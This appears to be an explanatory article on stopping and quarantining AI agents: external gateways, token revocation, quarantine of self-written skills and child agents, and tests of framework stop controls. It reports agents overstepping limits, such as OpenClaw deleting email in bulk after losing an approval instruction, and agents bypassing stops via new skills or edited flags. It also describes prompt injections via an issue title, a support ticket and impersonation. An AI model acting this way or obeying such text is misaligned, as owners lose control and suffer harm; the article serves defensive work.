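# Disconnecting and quarantining AI agents: stop controls outside the agent, and review of new tools, skills and child agents before activation

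## What it means to disconnect an agent or quarantine a tool

An AI agent is an AI model together with software that lets it take actions in a loop towards a goal. Besides producing text as a chatbot does, an agent can spend money, send messages, run code and start other agents, and nobody writes out its actions beforehand. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) explains that the model generates these actions while it runs, often from unstructured text such as a forwarded email thread.

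The owner of such a system needs two safeguards that work without the agent's cooperation. The first is a way to disconnect the agent by cutting off its access to models, tools, accounts or networks. The second is quarantine, which holds any tool, skill or further agent that the agent proposes to add where people can examine it but the agent can't yet use it.

### The parts of an agent, followed through one refund

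Take a shop that runs an agent to answer customers and issue refunds. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken.

The message goes first to the agent framework, the software that runs the agent's loop, calls its tools and offers built-in pause, cancel and timeout controls. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls much the same thing a "harness". The framework combines the shop's standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools into one long text and sends it to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers. A tool is a function that the framework can call, such as "look up an order" or "refund a payment". Many frameworks reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services.

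The model's first reply names the look-up tool and an order number. The framework calls the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The second reply names the refund tool and the amount, $40, but no money has moved yet. Joshi treats a model's reply as a request and leaves the decision to the software around it. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, makes the same point about email. The model outputs a request to send, and the program that holds the account sends the message. An owner can therefore stop an agent even if its model does not follow an instruction to stop, because the model's output has no effect until conventional software acts on it, and the owner can halt that software by the usual means.

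To make the refund call, the framework needs a credential, such as a key, password or token, that lets the agent use an account or service. In a careful set-up, the call then passes through a gateway, a separate service that receives the agent's requests and can block them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a gateway that blocks everything by default once the owner attaches a policy to it. A sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* allows refunds only for a user named John and below $500. A similar limit at the shop would allow the $40 refund, but it would also allow a hundred mistaken $40 refunds, because the rule applies to one request at a time.

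Finally, the payment service moves the money. This is the effect, a change the agent makes outside itself. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) treats an effect as happening at its commit point, after which the tool cannot reverse the action on its own. A stop can prevent the refund until then, but afterwards the shop can only try to get its money back.

The framework runs on a host machine, which also holds the agent's files, its logs and any keys someone has left there. Two other parts, skills and child agents, are present only some of the time. A skill is a stored package of instructions, and often code, that the agent loads for a kind of task. The shop might have one for damaged goods that lists the photographs to request. A child agent is an agent that another agent starts, usually with some of its own permissions. The shop's agent might start one to file a claim with the courier over the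 broken kettle while the parent goes on to the next customer.

### Six ways to stop it, and what each leaves behind

Suppose the owner finds one afternoon that the agent has been refunding people who aren't entitled to refunds. One more refund request is in the framework, not yet sent. Another is in the payment service's overnight queue, and the service has already checked its credential. The child agent is still working with the courier, using its own token.

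| Action | What it does | The unsent refund | What the owner has afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the agent's loop and leaves its permissions and connections in place | Waits, and goes out on resumption unless someone cancels it | An agent ready to carry on |
| Disconnect | Removes the agent's ability to reach models, tools, accounts or networks | Fails, if the cut covers the payment tool | A process that may still be running and retrying |
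| Isolate | Keeps the process and data intact and cuts contact with everything else | Fails, and new customer messages stop arriving too | The agent as it stood, for investigation |
| Revoke | Withdraws a credential or permission, so that services no longer accept it | Leaves the framework, and the payment service rejects it | An agent that still answers questions but cannot pay |
| Quarantine | Holds an agent, tool or skill where people can examine it but nothing can use it | Fails, if the refund tool is the thing in quarantine | A suspect part under review, with the rest possibly still in service |
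| Permanent removal | Deletes the agent with its accounts, credentials and schedules | Disappears | Whatever records someone saved first |

In practice, owners combine these actions. In one example from the trade publication TechTarget, a support agent issues refunds outside policy, and the remedy is to disable the agent, revoke its tool access and halt its open sessions. Each action can also be narrow or broad. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes cuts at levels from a single chip to whole networks.

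Revoking is the action most easily confused with related actions. Okta, which sells login and identity services, describes a "kill switch" for agents in which an administrator disables three things: the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues its permissions. The agent can then get no new tokens, but the tokens it already has stay valid until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. If a shop disabled its agent without revoking its tokens, the agent could still issue refunds with an old one.

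None of the six actions stops the refund in the overnight queue. The payment service has already accepted it and has no reason to check the credential again, so stopping it takes a separate request to that service. The child agent's token may also remain valid if the owner revokes only the parent's. The owner wants quiescence, the state in which a withdrawn permission can no longer cause any new effect, even through work already delegated. The term comes from *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), which treats a cancelled task, a dead process and a revoked token as separate pieces of evidence, none of which is enough to establish quiescence.

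Vendors use these terms differently. TechTarget's "session quarantine" is a soft pause of one thread or queue. The software firm MuleSoft has a "quarantine" button that blocks a running agent from its model, which in the terms above is a partial disconnection. Perez points out that after such a block, the framework can still carry out tool calls the model has already produced.

### What makes a stopping path external

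An external path is a way of stopping an agent that the agent itself cannot change, block or imitate. Three checks cover most of this: the agent cannot edit the mechanism, it holds none of the keys that operate it, and separate software carries out the order. These precautions are warranted because OpenAI agents under test broke out of their sandbox in July 2026.

The first path is a stop message in the chat. The owner types "stop all refunds", the framework adds the words to the model's input, and the order takes effect only if the model's next output complies. This path fails the third check because the agent has to carry out its own stop. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, was trying OpenClaw when it began deleting her email in bulk. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that she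 sent it orders to stop from her phone, but they had no effect and she had to run to the computer.

A stop order sent in chat can fail for the owner, and it can also work for someone imitating the owner. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that a tester changed a Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the tester and the agent had already talked, the agent refused the tester's requests, because Discord user IDs stay the same when a display name changes. In a new private channel, the agent accepted the tester as its owner and began preparing a system shutdown.

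(A Stop button beside the chat box is a different mechanism, since pressing it sends a command to the framework and bypasses the model. It still relies on the agent's own software, and in each of the six frameworks that Khan tested at least one built-in stop control let effects through.)

The second case is a flag in a settings file on the host machine. The flag switches refunds on or off, and the framework checks it before every refund. This is better than chat because ordinary code reads the flag, so the stop doesn't depend on the model's agreement. But the agent can run commands on that machine, and could switch refunds back on with one of them. It could do so without scheming against the owner, for example if it was asked to find out why refunds had stopped and "fixed" the flag. Joshi lists a similar failure, in which an agent program's own shell writes a more permissive value into the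 file that sets the program's mode. Joshi tags this failure "Believed", which means it was reasoned out or observed but not fully tested.

Write protection on the file is only a partial remedy. A sandbox rule of the kind Joshi describes applies to a path, the address of a file, regardless of which file is there. If the agent can rename the folder above, it can move the protected file aside and put another in its place. Joshi's rule therefore forbids creating, renaming or removing the path or its parent folders. Even then, the flag would pass the first check but fail the third, because the framework that has to read the flag and act on it is part of the agent.

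A block at a separate gateway can pass all three. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes the steps in the company's own product. Every request from an agent carries a token with a verified identity. An operator opens a suspect agent's record, reads its warning history and presses the quarantine button. A proxy, which relays requests between the agent and the model, then refuses any request with that identity. The operator can reverse the quarantine in seconds. The agent's software has no part in these steps. The shop would also want a similar block in front of the refund agent's payment tool, to catch calls the model had already produced.

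For a block at the gateway to hold, the agent must not have an administrator's credential for the console. It must also have no second identity, because MuleSoft matches names character for character and would not block the agent under another name. The most demanding condition is complete mediation, which means that every action with an effect passes through the gateway. AWS says its own enforcement covers the tool traffic that owners route through the gateway. If the payment key is also in a file on the host machine, the agent can call the payment service directly despite the block. The gateway should also fail closed, meaning that actions are refused when it is broken or unreachable, because otherwise an outage would lift the block.

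A component called a "gateway" does not necessarily provide any of this. OpenClaw has one, but *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a module on the agent's own host that assembles the context and invokes the model, which makes it part of the framework.

The older model for these controls is the emergency stop in industrial plants. Under ISO 13850, the international standard that Perez quotes, a single human action triggers the stop, which overrides all other functions. Cutting power to an industrial machine ends its work, but a disconnected agent's work may continue on other people's computers. The owner can often only request that this work stop, and *Airlock* (2026) notes that under MCP the receiver of a cancel request may ignore it.

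### Why the same owner needs quarantine

An owner can disconnect only the tools, credentials and child agents they know about. On Monday the shop's list has one payment tool, one credential and no child agents. During the week the agent hits the refund limit a few times and writes itself a skill that gives unhappy customers store credit through the gift-card service, using a different key. This skill is a derived tool, meaning one that an agent wrote itself or adapted from another tool. The agent also starts three child agents to clear a backlog. On Friday the owner finds the bad refunds and blocks the payment tool, but the agent keeps issuing store credit and the child agents keep working with whatever permissions they received.

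Zhu and Wang list things that can carry an agent's authority onwards, including child processes, delegated credentials, queue records, timers and reservations. A new tool or child agent can create any of these, and a later disconnect must cover them too. Child agents are particularly difficult. South warns that when agents start sub-agents, there is no clear mechanism for narrowing permissions at each link in the chain, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) repeats the observation that stopping an agent may require action on each of its sub-agents.

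In January 2026 an attacker opened an issue, a public problem report, on the software project behind Cline, an AI coding assistant. The issue's title contained a hidden instruction to install a package. An AI workflow that sorted these reports processed the title, and the attacker then exploited several other weaknesses to get the package into an official Cline update. According to Krebs on Security, thousands of systems ended up with OpenClaw, a second AI agent, installed with full system access and without their owners' consent. Disconnecting Cline at that point would have left OpenClaw in place, so the useful time to intervene was before OpenClaw first ran.

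Skills deserve the same suspicion, even when they look like plain instructions. Joshi groups them with other extensions, which are files that can name programs to run or grant permission to use tools. Joshi also records a failure in which a skill's list of allowed tools bypasses a rule that forbids those tools. Many skills also come from strangers. OpenClaw users download theirs from ClawHub, a public repository, and the security tester Jamieson O'Reilly demonstrated how easily an attacker could use it to spread a malicious skill.

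Quarantine puts a step between proposing an addition and using it. The agent may write the store-credit skill, but the skill has no effect until activation, the step at which a quarantined tool, skill or child agent becomes usable in real work. Before activation, somebody can find out which service the skill calls and which key it needs, then reject the skill or add the service and key to the list that a disconnect must cover. The three checks for an external path apply here too. If activation means moving a file out of a quarantine folder on the host machine, an agent that can run commands can approve its own skill.

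## Why a stop control must sit outside the agent's own software

A stop control inside the agent framework can fail even when the agent doesn't try to get around it. Khan tested the approval, cancel and timeout controls of six open-source frameworks, mostly without running a model, and traced the failures to ordinary software timing. A framework often runs several things at once, and a stop may reach only some of them.

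### What an owner expects from a stop

Khan reduces the owner's expectations to four requirements. Each applies to a run, meaning one execution of the agent on a task.

- Approval: while the run waits for a person's decision, none of the effects that the owner wanted to control happens.
- Rejection: an effect that the person rejects never happens.
- Resumption: when a paused run continues, each effect happens at most once.
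- Cancellation and timeout: once the framework has reported the stop, no further effect of the run lands.

No vendor formally promises all this. LangGraph, one of the six frameworks, has documentation that describes a way to "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", and Khan argues that readers will take this to mean that the whole run pauses. That seems fair, since an owner who asks to approve refunds is not thinking about how the framework schedules its work. Khan still calls the failures a mismatch between expectation and behaviour, and leaves the maintainers to say which are bugs.

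The other five frameworks are LangGraph.js (a JavaScript version of LangGraph), LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. All but CrewAI support approval before an action. The version of CrewAI that Khan tested collects human feedback only after the tool has run, so Khan leaves it out of the approval results.

For each requirement, Khan wrote a probe, the smallest program that could break it. Plain functions stand in for the model and the tools, and each "effect" is a line that a function adds to a log. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure, then checked whether the line appeared after the stop. Nothing in a probe is random, so a failure must come from the framework. Every result was the same in at least three separate computing environments. The probes can prove that a failure is possible, but they can't measure how often it happens in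 real use.

### Four ways an action gets past a stop

Suppose the shop's owner has to approve any refund above $500. The model's reply contains two requests, one for a $900 refund and one for an email telling the customer that the money is on its way. The framework handles the requests in parallel. It pauses the refund and alerts the owner, but the pause doesn't cover the email, so the email goes out. The owner then rejects the refund, but the customer has already received the email promising it.

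Khan calls this a "sibling leak" and found it in all five frameworks that have an approval gate. The owner could not have prevented it by responding faster, because the framework finishes the parallel action before it gives anyone a chance to say no. In one demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection.

In Khan's tests of LangGraph, the only actions that ran during an approval pause were those in the same step as the approval. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows, each with one approval point. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval ran during the pause, but none of the 363 actions after the approval did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions in later steps. A developer who lays out the steps by hand can therefore keep risky actions from running early by putting them after the approval, but this doesn't help when the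 model decides which actions to request together.

Resuming a workflow can repeat an action. Suppose one step of the shop's workflow issues a $20 store credit and then asks the owner to approve a larger refund. When the owner approves, LangGraph reruns the step from the beginning, and the customer receives a second $20 credit. LangGraph's documentation mentions this behaviour. Three of the other frameworks record completed work and do not repeat it.

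Cancelling a task may not stop a tool that is already running. For example, a refund tool might be waiting for the payment service when the owner presses Cancel. The framework drops the task and reports it as cancelled, but the tool runs on its own thread, a separate line of execution that the framework cannot interrupt. A second later, the thread completes the payment.

A timeout can go wrong in much the same way. Suppose the framework gives the refund tool 30 seconds, but the payment service is slow. The framework reports a timeout, and the refund goes through at 34 seconds. By then the owner may have read "timed out" as "not paid" and sent the money again by hand.

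| Framework | Parallel action runs during approval pause | Action repeats after resumption | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tool has its own thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool has its own thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool has its own thread | Yes |
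| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, if the tool has its own thread | No |
| CrewAI | No approval gate before actions | No result | Yes, if the tool has its own thread | The action lands, and only then does the timeout appear |

The "No" cells show that frameworks can avoid some of these faults. For instance, OpenAI's framework does not allow a timeout on a tool it cannot interrupt, so a developer discovers the problem before the agent runs.

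Khan tested versions from mid-2026. *Airlock* compared the documentation and code of several later releases but did not repeat Khan's probes. It found that stopping a running task still depended mostly on the task responding to the stop request, and that every check before an effect still ran inside the framework's own process. CrewAI had added a hook that runs before each tool call, but some errors in the hook let the call go ahead.

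### How often real models trigger the leak

The sibling leak can occur only when a model outputs a request for a risky action alongside something else. Khan connected live models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that had often produced this combination in earlier trials. Each model had 300 runs.

| Model | Runs in which the action happened during the pause | Same test with an external gate |
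|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek (chat model) | 0 | 0 |
| Total of 1,200 | 215 | 0 |

Khan's test program put the approval pause on one branch and the risky action on the branch beside it, so a leak was certain whenever a model asked for both together. All 215 such requests leaked. That total only measures how often these models make the request on tasks chosen to provoke it. On the full set of ten tasks, GPT-4o made it in 14% of the runs in which it called the risky tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%.

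The combination was even rarer in ordinary work. Khan recorded 431 turns of tool use by GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, an independent benchmark of customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. In 71 of those turns, a model requested an action that would need approval, but it never requested a harmless look-up in the same turn. The models tended to look things up in parallel and then act one step at a time, so these turns did not trigger the fault in the framework.

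Those habits are a weak safeguard. GPT-4o put two or more writes (actions that change something) into one turn in 9 of its 52 turns that needed approval. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it requested both together in all 500 runs. Such jobs are fairly common. In τ-bench, 45 of the 115 shop tasks need at least two writes.

An attacker can also cause this combination. Khan hid an instruction in a support ticket that told the model to issue a refund. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside its look-ups in 95 of 100 runs, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. Whenever a model followed the instruction, the refund went out during the approval pause.

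Some of this is supported by 13 public reports that Khan collected from other users, describing failures to resume, cancel or handle several approvals correctly. None describes a parallel action that took effect while someone was still deciding. An owner might never notice such an action, but so far the evidence for that harm comes from experiments.

### SoundGate, a gate outside the framework

Khan's theoretical argument for a separate gate begins with a framework that runs a step's actions in parallel and pauses only the one awaiting approval. The framework can make the other actions wait too, which gives up the parallelism, or it can let them run, which leaks their effects while the approval is still pending. The only other option is for a component outside the step's schedule to decide on each action before it takes effect.

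This does not prove that the component must be a separate program, because a framework could contain it, as Khan says. The reasons for putting it outside are practical. One external gate can serve several frameworks and keep working when they are updated, whereas an internal fix has to work in every version of every framework. The agent also could not edit a separate gate as it could the shop's settings file.

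Switching to sturdier workflow software does not remove the need either. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system that records each completed action so that a workflow can survive crashes. It did not repeat actions on resumption, but a parallel action still ran while an approval was pending. (Temporal's documentation never suggests otherwise.)

Khan's own gate, SoundGate, is a small program that runs separately from the framework. A short wrapper around each tool has to ask it for permission before the tool does anything outside. The request names the run, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then makes its checks in a fixed order:

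1. If the owner has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action in this run, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the request until a person decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the action, and the wrapper performs it.

If the shop owner had marked such emails for approval, the email about the $900 refund would wait at step 4, and it would never go out if the owner rejected it. Step 2 catches the second store credit. Step 1 catches the refund tool that was still running after cancellation, if the tool has not yet requested its release. Other branches of the agent's work continue during a hold, and look-ups never go to the gate.

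The gate can detect a repeated action only if the repeat has the same key as the original. A key such as "refund, order 1187" stays the same when the framework repeats a step. If the framework instead generates a new identifier for each attempt, the gate treats the repeat as new and releases it. If two different refunds share a key, the gate blocks the second, but that error is at least visible.

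When every action went through SoundGate, none of the earlier violations occurred in any of the six frameworks Khan tested. The gate also released all 20 legitimate writes in 20 τ-bench shop conversations, though this is a small sample and approval was automatic. The median delay was 1.1 milliseconds per write and the maximum was 3.3, in conversations that lasted over half a minute. If the gate also saves each decision to disk before responding, so that a crash cannot erase it, the median delay rises to around 7 to 11 milliseconds, which is still very short compared with the time a person takes to decide.

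Khan also checked the gate's logic mathematically. One proof covers the four rules for requests that arrive one at a time, and a second extends the safety conditions to any number of runs and actions. A program called a model checker checked 74.8 million distinct states, with requests, decisions and cancellations in every possible order, and found no violation. These results apply to a mathematical model of the gate, so Khan also ran 12 million random operations on both the model and the real code, and found no differences.

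The checking found bugs. In an early version, an agent could submit an action that needed approval, then resubmit it marked as not needing approval. The gate released it, and a later approval released it a second time. Ordinary testing had missed this bug, and Khan has since fixed it.

### Making the gate the only way out

None of this helps with an action that never reaches the gate. The wrapper is about 22 lines of Python, and most of the work is finding every tool in a large system that can change something outside that system. If a developer misses one, it keeps running without warning and with no way to stop it. Khan supplies a program that searches the code for unwrapped tools, but it misses calls inside other companies' packages and calls that the software assembles while running.

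Models can also call tools that do not exist. Llama 3.3 70B did this in 117 of 1,000 runs, using names it had made up. Some frameworks might pass an unknown name to a general-purpose handler that tries to carry out the request. That handler also needs a wrapper, unless it rejects unknown names.

The stronger remedy is to have the operating system enforce the route. Khan built two versions for Linux. One places the tools in a private network that contains the gate and has no connection to the outside. The other leaves the network unchanged and has the kernel refuse any connection from the tools to an address other than the gate's. In both versions, a tool that the developer forgot to route through the gate produces an error the first time it tries to act, which alerts the developer to the omission.

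Under rules this strict, a refund tool that can reach only the gate cannot reach the payment service, even after the gate has approved the call. This problem did not arise in Khan's tests under confinement because they used scripted models and no outside services. In production, something on the gate's side would have to relay the approved call, as MuleSoft's proxy relays calls to the model. The relay is also a sensible place to keep the payment key, because then the agent never holds it.

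Network rules also miss data that leaves by another route. A tool could write a file to a shared folder, and a different program with its own internet access could then send it. Programs on one machine can also pass messages through local connections or shared memory. In Khan's test, an unrestricted stand-in tool succeeded with all three methods, but an additional kernel filter blocked them all. An owner has to add that filter separately and make exceptions for folders that tools legitimately use.

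Approvals are another weak point. SoundGate accepts a decision only if it carries a code computed with a secret that the approver's software holds, and in Khan's tests it rejected approvals without a valid code. It cannot detect a false approval from someone who has stolen the secret, taken over the approval screen or pressured the operator. The shop must therefore keep the secret off the agent's host machine, because the agent could read it there and approve its own refunds.

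Nor can the gate call back an action that it has released.

### Stop signals that the model has to obey

A gate works whatever the model does, whereas a stop message must reach the model and the model must comply, and either step can fail. In the OpenClaw case, Summer Yue had told the agent to ask for approval before acting on her email. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent lost that instruction during context compaction, in which a framework shortens a long conversation to fit the model's input. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

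*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) uses a benchmark called KILLBENCH to measure how often models comply with a stop message that reaches them. Its setting differs from the shop's. The defender runs a website that a stranger's agent visits to do something harmful, and has no access to the agent's software. The defender can only put text on the page and hope that the agent halts when it reads it.

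The benchmark has 550 harmful requests in eight categories, including harassment, collecting personal data and scanning sites for security holes. The researchers tested ordinary text agents, agents that also process images, agents told in advance to ignore any halt signal, and one agent whose model had lost its safety training. The models included GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.3. The halt text appeared on the second page each agent opened.

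The study compared four kinds of text. The first three were a command that imitates an official system message, a legal notice citing computer-misuse laws, and a string of odd characters that an algorithm had tuned to make a different model refuse. The fourth, called AutoGuard, came from an automated search for wording that persuades a model that its task is unauthorised.

Some models refuse a harmful request before they see any halt text, and the researchers exclude those runs when calculating the halt rate. With AutoGuard, for example, the ordinary GPT-5.2 agent refused on its own in 24.18% of runs and halted after reading the text in 62.75%. Excluding the refusals leaves 75.82% of runs, so the halt rate is 62.75 divided by 75.82, or 82.76%.

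| Text on the page | Harmful runs halted on reading it (average over 13 combinations of agent and model) | Harmless tasks completed with the text present (GPT-5.2 only) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.66% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.00% |
| Imitation system message | 46.3% | 0.80% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.60% |
| Tuned characters | 3.7% | 48.39% |

AutoGuard's halt rate varied widely between agents. It halted 98.11% of runs by the Grok-4.3 agent that could process images, so about one run in fifty continued. When agents had instructions to ignore halt signals, it halted an average of 16.4% of runs, and for one of these agents, running on the model Gemma4, it halted 1.26%. Whoever configures an agent can therefore prevent most halts by adding a paragraph of text to its instructions.

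The results in the right-hand column may be more damaging. Text that was effective at stopping harmful agents also stopped most of the harmless ones, because it worked on any agent that read it, whatever its task. A site that put such text on every page would also shut out its customers' shopping assistants.

These figures are also close to a best case for the defender. The researchers made sure that each agent saw the text, whereas a real agent might skip the page or remove the text. They ran each combination once, tested only web agents, and measured whether the agent halted, not whether it had done damage. A text signal may still be worth having for a website visited by a stranger's agent. But an agent's owner can put a gate in front of its tools, so has no reason to depend on a method with these results.

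### When the gate itself breaks

Sending every action through one gate makes that gate a single point of failure. If it crashes on a busy Saturday and blocks every action, the shop can't issue refunds until somebody repairs it. The owner must decide beforehand whether the gate should fail closed like this or fail open, which lets every action through.

SoundGate fails closed. Khan tested this by never starting the gate, and then by killing it mid-run. In both cases the wrapper got no answer and did not perform the action. After a restart, the gate read back its saved log and still blocked a repeat of an action it had released before the crash. If it finds damage in the middle of that log, it will not start until an operator has dealt with the damage. That prolongs the outage, but a gate that had lost its record of a cancellation could release a refund the owner had already stopped.

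When the gate fails, blocking is the right default for payments, messages, deletions and other actions that can't be undone. A late refund annoys a customer, but the shop can still send it later. Failing open would also let anyone bypass the gate by crashing it, including an agent that overloaded it with retries.

Spare copies can shorten the outages. Khan ran three copies of the gate together and killed the lead copy. Another took over within 1.9 seconds and still had the record of released actions. The copies have to agree on each decision, so network delay slows them down. With a simulated delay of 10 milliseconds per round trip, a single client waited a median of 21.5 milliseconds per action. The test showed one successful takeover on one machine, and Khan's proofs do not cover the software that coordinates the copies.

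Failing closed causes problems when an action has several stages. A card payment often begins with an authorisation, which reserves the money, and ends with a capture, which takes it. If the gate goes down between the two and blocks the capture, the customer's money stays reserved but the purchase doesn't go through. The shop needs a routine for finding and releasing these reservations after an outage.

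A controller that fails closed can still miss faulty actions if the system allows actions by default. Unlike SoundGate, *Airlock*'s controller lets an action within an agent's permissions go ahead unless the controller has placed a hold on it. In a stress test with 63 agents, records of what they were doing reached the controller tens of seconds late. The controller was cautious and never lifted a hold too early or declared the fault contained. But it blocked every faulty action after the alarm in only 1 of 22 runs, because many had taken effect before their records arrived.

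Failing open is defensible when a missed action would do more harm than a wrong one and somebody can reverse the wrong one. The shop's agent might label incoming messages by urgency. A wrong label does little harm, but if labelling stops, a message about a dangerous fault in a kettle could sit unread all weekend. Failing open is also defensible for alerts to staff, because missing one can be serious, while a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. Look-ups that change nothing don't need a gate, though an owner may want to restrict them for privacy.

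It is therefore better to make this choice for each kind of action than for the agent as a whole. The owner also needs a way to stop actions that fail open without depending on the gate, such as revoking the credential that the labelling tool uses. Otherwise, if the gate crashes after the owner has ordered a full stop, the agent would start applying labels and sending alerts again.

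## Choosing where to cut the agent off

An owner can cut off an agent at the gateway in front of its tools, its access to the model, the identity service that issues its credentials, its outgoing network traffic, the sandbox or host machine it runs on, or the power supply. Feldgoise and colleagues call these places "intervention levels". Each has an "intervention owner", meaning whoever has technical control of it, which may not be the company that built or uses the agent. For instance, the shop with the refund agent probably rents its machine from a cloud company, so it can delete the machine through that company's website but can't cut the power.

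| Cutting point | Who controls it | What stops at once | What carries on | What else it harms | How an agent could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | The model's provider, or whoever runs a proxy in front of it | New replies from that model | Tool calls the model has already produced | Other agents that use the same key or account | With a key to a second model, or a model on its own machine |
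| Tool gateway | The agent's owner | New tool calls through the gateway | The model's replies, and any action that bypasses the gateway | Other agents, if the block covers a whole tool | With a direct route to the service, or an administrator's login |
| Identity service | Whoever manages logins for the owner | New tokens | Calls with existing tokens | Anything else that gets tokens from the same server | With a key from elsewhere, or a second identity |
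| Outgoing network traffic | The network's administrator | New connections to the outside | Work on local files | Other programs on that network, possibly including the logs | With a credential that can edit the firewall |
| Sandbox or host | Whoever runs the machine | Every process inside | Child agents on other machines | Other agents on the same host, and unsaved evidence | With a scheduled restart, or a copy on another machine |
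| Power or hardware | The owner of the machine or data centre | All computing on that hardware | Anything on other hardware | Everyone else who uses the hardware | With a copy elsewhere, or control of a remote power switch |

Jobs that another company has already accepted, such as the refund in the payment service's overnight queue, survive every cut in the table.

### Access to the model

An agent soon stops acting when it is cut off from its model, because the framework receives no new requests to carry out. The main advantage of this cut is that the owner doesn't need a list of the agent's tools. When the shop's agent wrote itself a skill for giving store credit, blocking the refund tool didn't stop that skill. Blocking the model would have stopped both refunds and store credit, once the framework had carried out the model's last requests.

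MuleSoft's quarantine button makes this kind of cut. The owner chooses which claim, or fact in an agent's token, identifies the agent. MuleSoft uses that choice in two rules, one that flags suspicious behaviour and one that blocks. If somebody sets the rules to different claims, the operator may see one name flagged and block another that matches nothing. The blocking rule works only at model proxies where somebody has applied it, so a quarantined agent can still use any proxy the owner forgot.

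MuleSoft offers quarantine only on gateways that customers run themselves. Each gateway needs a certificate to connect to MuleSoft's central platform, and MuleSoft's *Self-Managed Omni Gateway Security Best Practices* tells customers to renew it before it expires. If a customer let the certificate lapse, a quarantine ordered from the console might never reach the gateway.

MuleSoft claims much more in its marketing. It says an operator can limit a stop to one request, session or agent, or extend it to an entire tenant (a customer's whole account). It also says that no proxy will carry a quarantined agent's traffic and no neighbouring agent will accept its requests. The company's instructions for the feature cover only blocking an agent's identity at proxies that have the rule. The finer scopes may well exist, but an owner who plans to rely on them should test them first. MuleSoft recommends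 practising a stop and a restore on an agent that isn't in real use.

The security company CrowdStrike launched an "AI Kill Switch" on 3 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), the working part blocks an agent's access to its models through a connected gateway, either CrowdStrike's own or another company's. CrowdStrike was still developing controls for devices, cloud systems, identities, applications and browsers. It planned to add on-device termination of agents "soon" but gave no date.

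CrowdStrike's publicity could lead readers to expect more than the product yet offered. CrowdStrike's *Watch the Fal.Con Europe keynotes* (2026) advertises the ability to "terminate rogue agents at the root". The press release quoted in Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) adds that a defender can block the agent from launching again and cut off its access to the company network. But the summary of a blog post by CrowdStrike (2026) presents control over model access only as a foundation for containing agents later. A customer who bought the product that week should have planned only on being able to cut off an agent's access to its model.

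Cutting off an agent's access to a model will also fail if the agent has another model to use. NVIDIA, the chip company, describes a set-up in which an agent uses a model on the owner's graphics hardware and sends nothing to the cloud. A block at an outside provider would not affect that agent. Many frameworks also let a developer name a second provider to use when the first is unavailable, and the framework may treat a block as an outage. The agent could then switch models without intending to escape.

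### The tool gateway

A block at the tool gateway is closer to where the harm happens. The shop can block refunds and leave order look-ups running, so customers still get answers about their parcels. SoundGate and the condition of complete mediation both apply at this point.

CrowdStrike's controls show how easily an agent's action can miss a gate. The company uses agents to practise hacking, and its *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes the seven layers of controls around them. One program checks tool calls and another checks commands typed into the shell, the machine's command line. Neither program backs up the other. CrowdStrike acknowledges that an agent could bypass both through a channel nobody had anticipated, so it relies on limits around the process, the machine and the network to catch what the gates miss. The company reports, from its own tests, that none of its hacking agents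 has ever left its sandbox.

When these gates block an action, they return a message with the reason, so that the agent looks for a permitted way to do the job instead of retrying. This is sensible in everyday use but could backfire after an emergency stop, because an agent that learns it can't issue refunds may look for another way to satisfy an unhappy customer. The shop's agent had already found one, store credit. If the owner doesn't yet understand the fault, blocking every tool that can change something is safer than blocking only the refund tool.

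Blocking an agent's tools does not stop the model from running, so the owner keeps paying for it. If the agent is stuck in an expensive loop, cutting off its access to the model is better than blocking its tools.

### The identity service and the tokens it has already issued

Okta's kill switch stops only new tokens, and nothing triggers it automatically. Okta advises customers who need a fast response to set up their own monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure until Okta releases automatic triggers.

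Okta's sales material, by contrast, advertises an "instant kill switch" with containment across every system. Another page describes a feature called Universal Logout, with which Okta "can instantly revoke all access tokens". That feature may perform the revocation that the support article leaves to administrators. An owner needs to find out before an emergency whether administrators must still revoke tokens themselves.

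Suppose the agent's token has 50 minutes left, the agent makes two calls a second, and a new block takes 5 seconds to reach every copy of the gateway. These figures make the arithmetic easy and don't describe any particular product.

- If the owner stops only new tokens, the agent can make 50 × 60 × 2 = 6,000 more calls.
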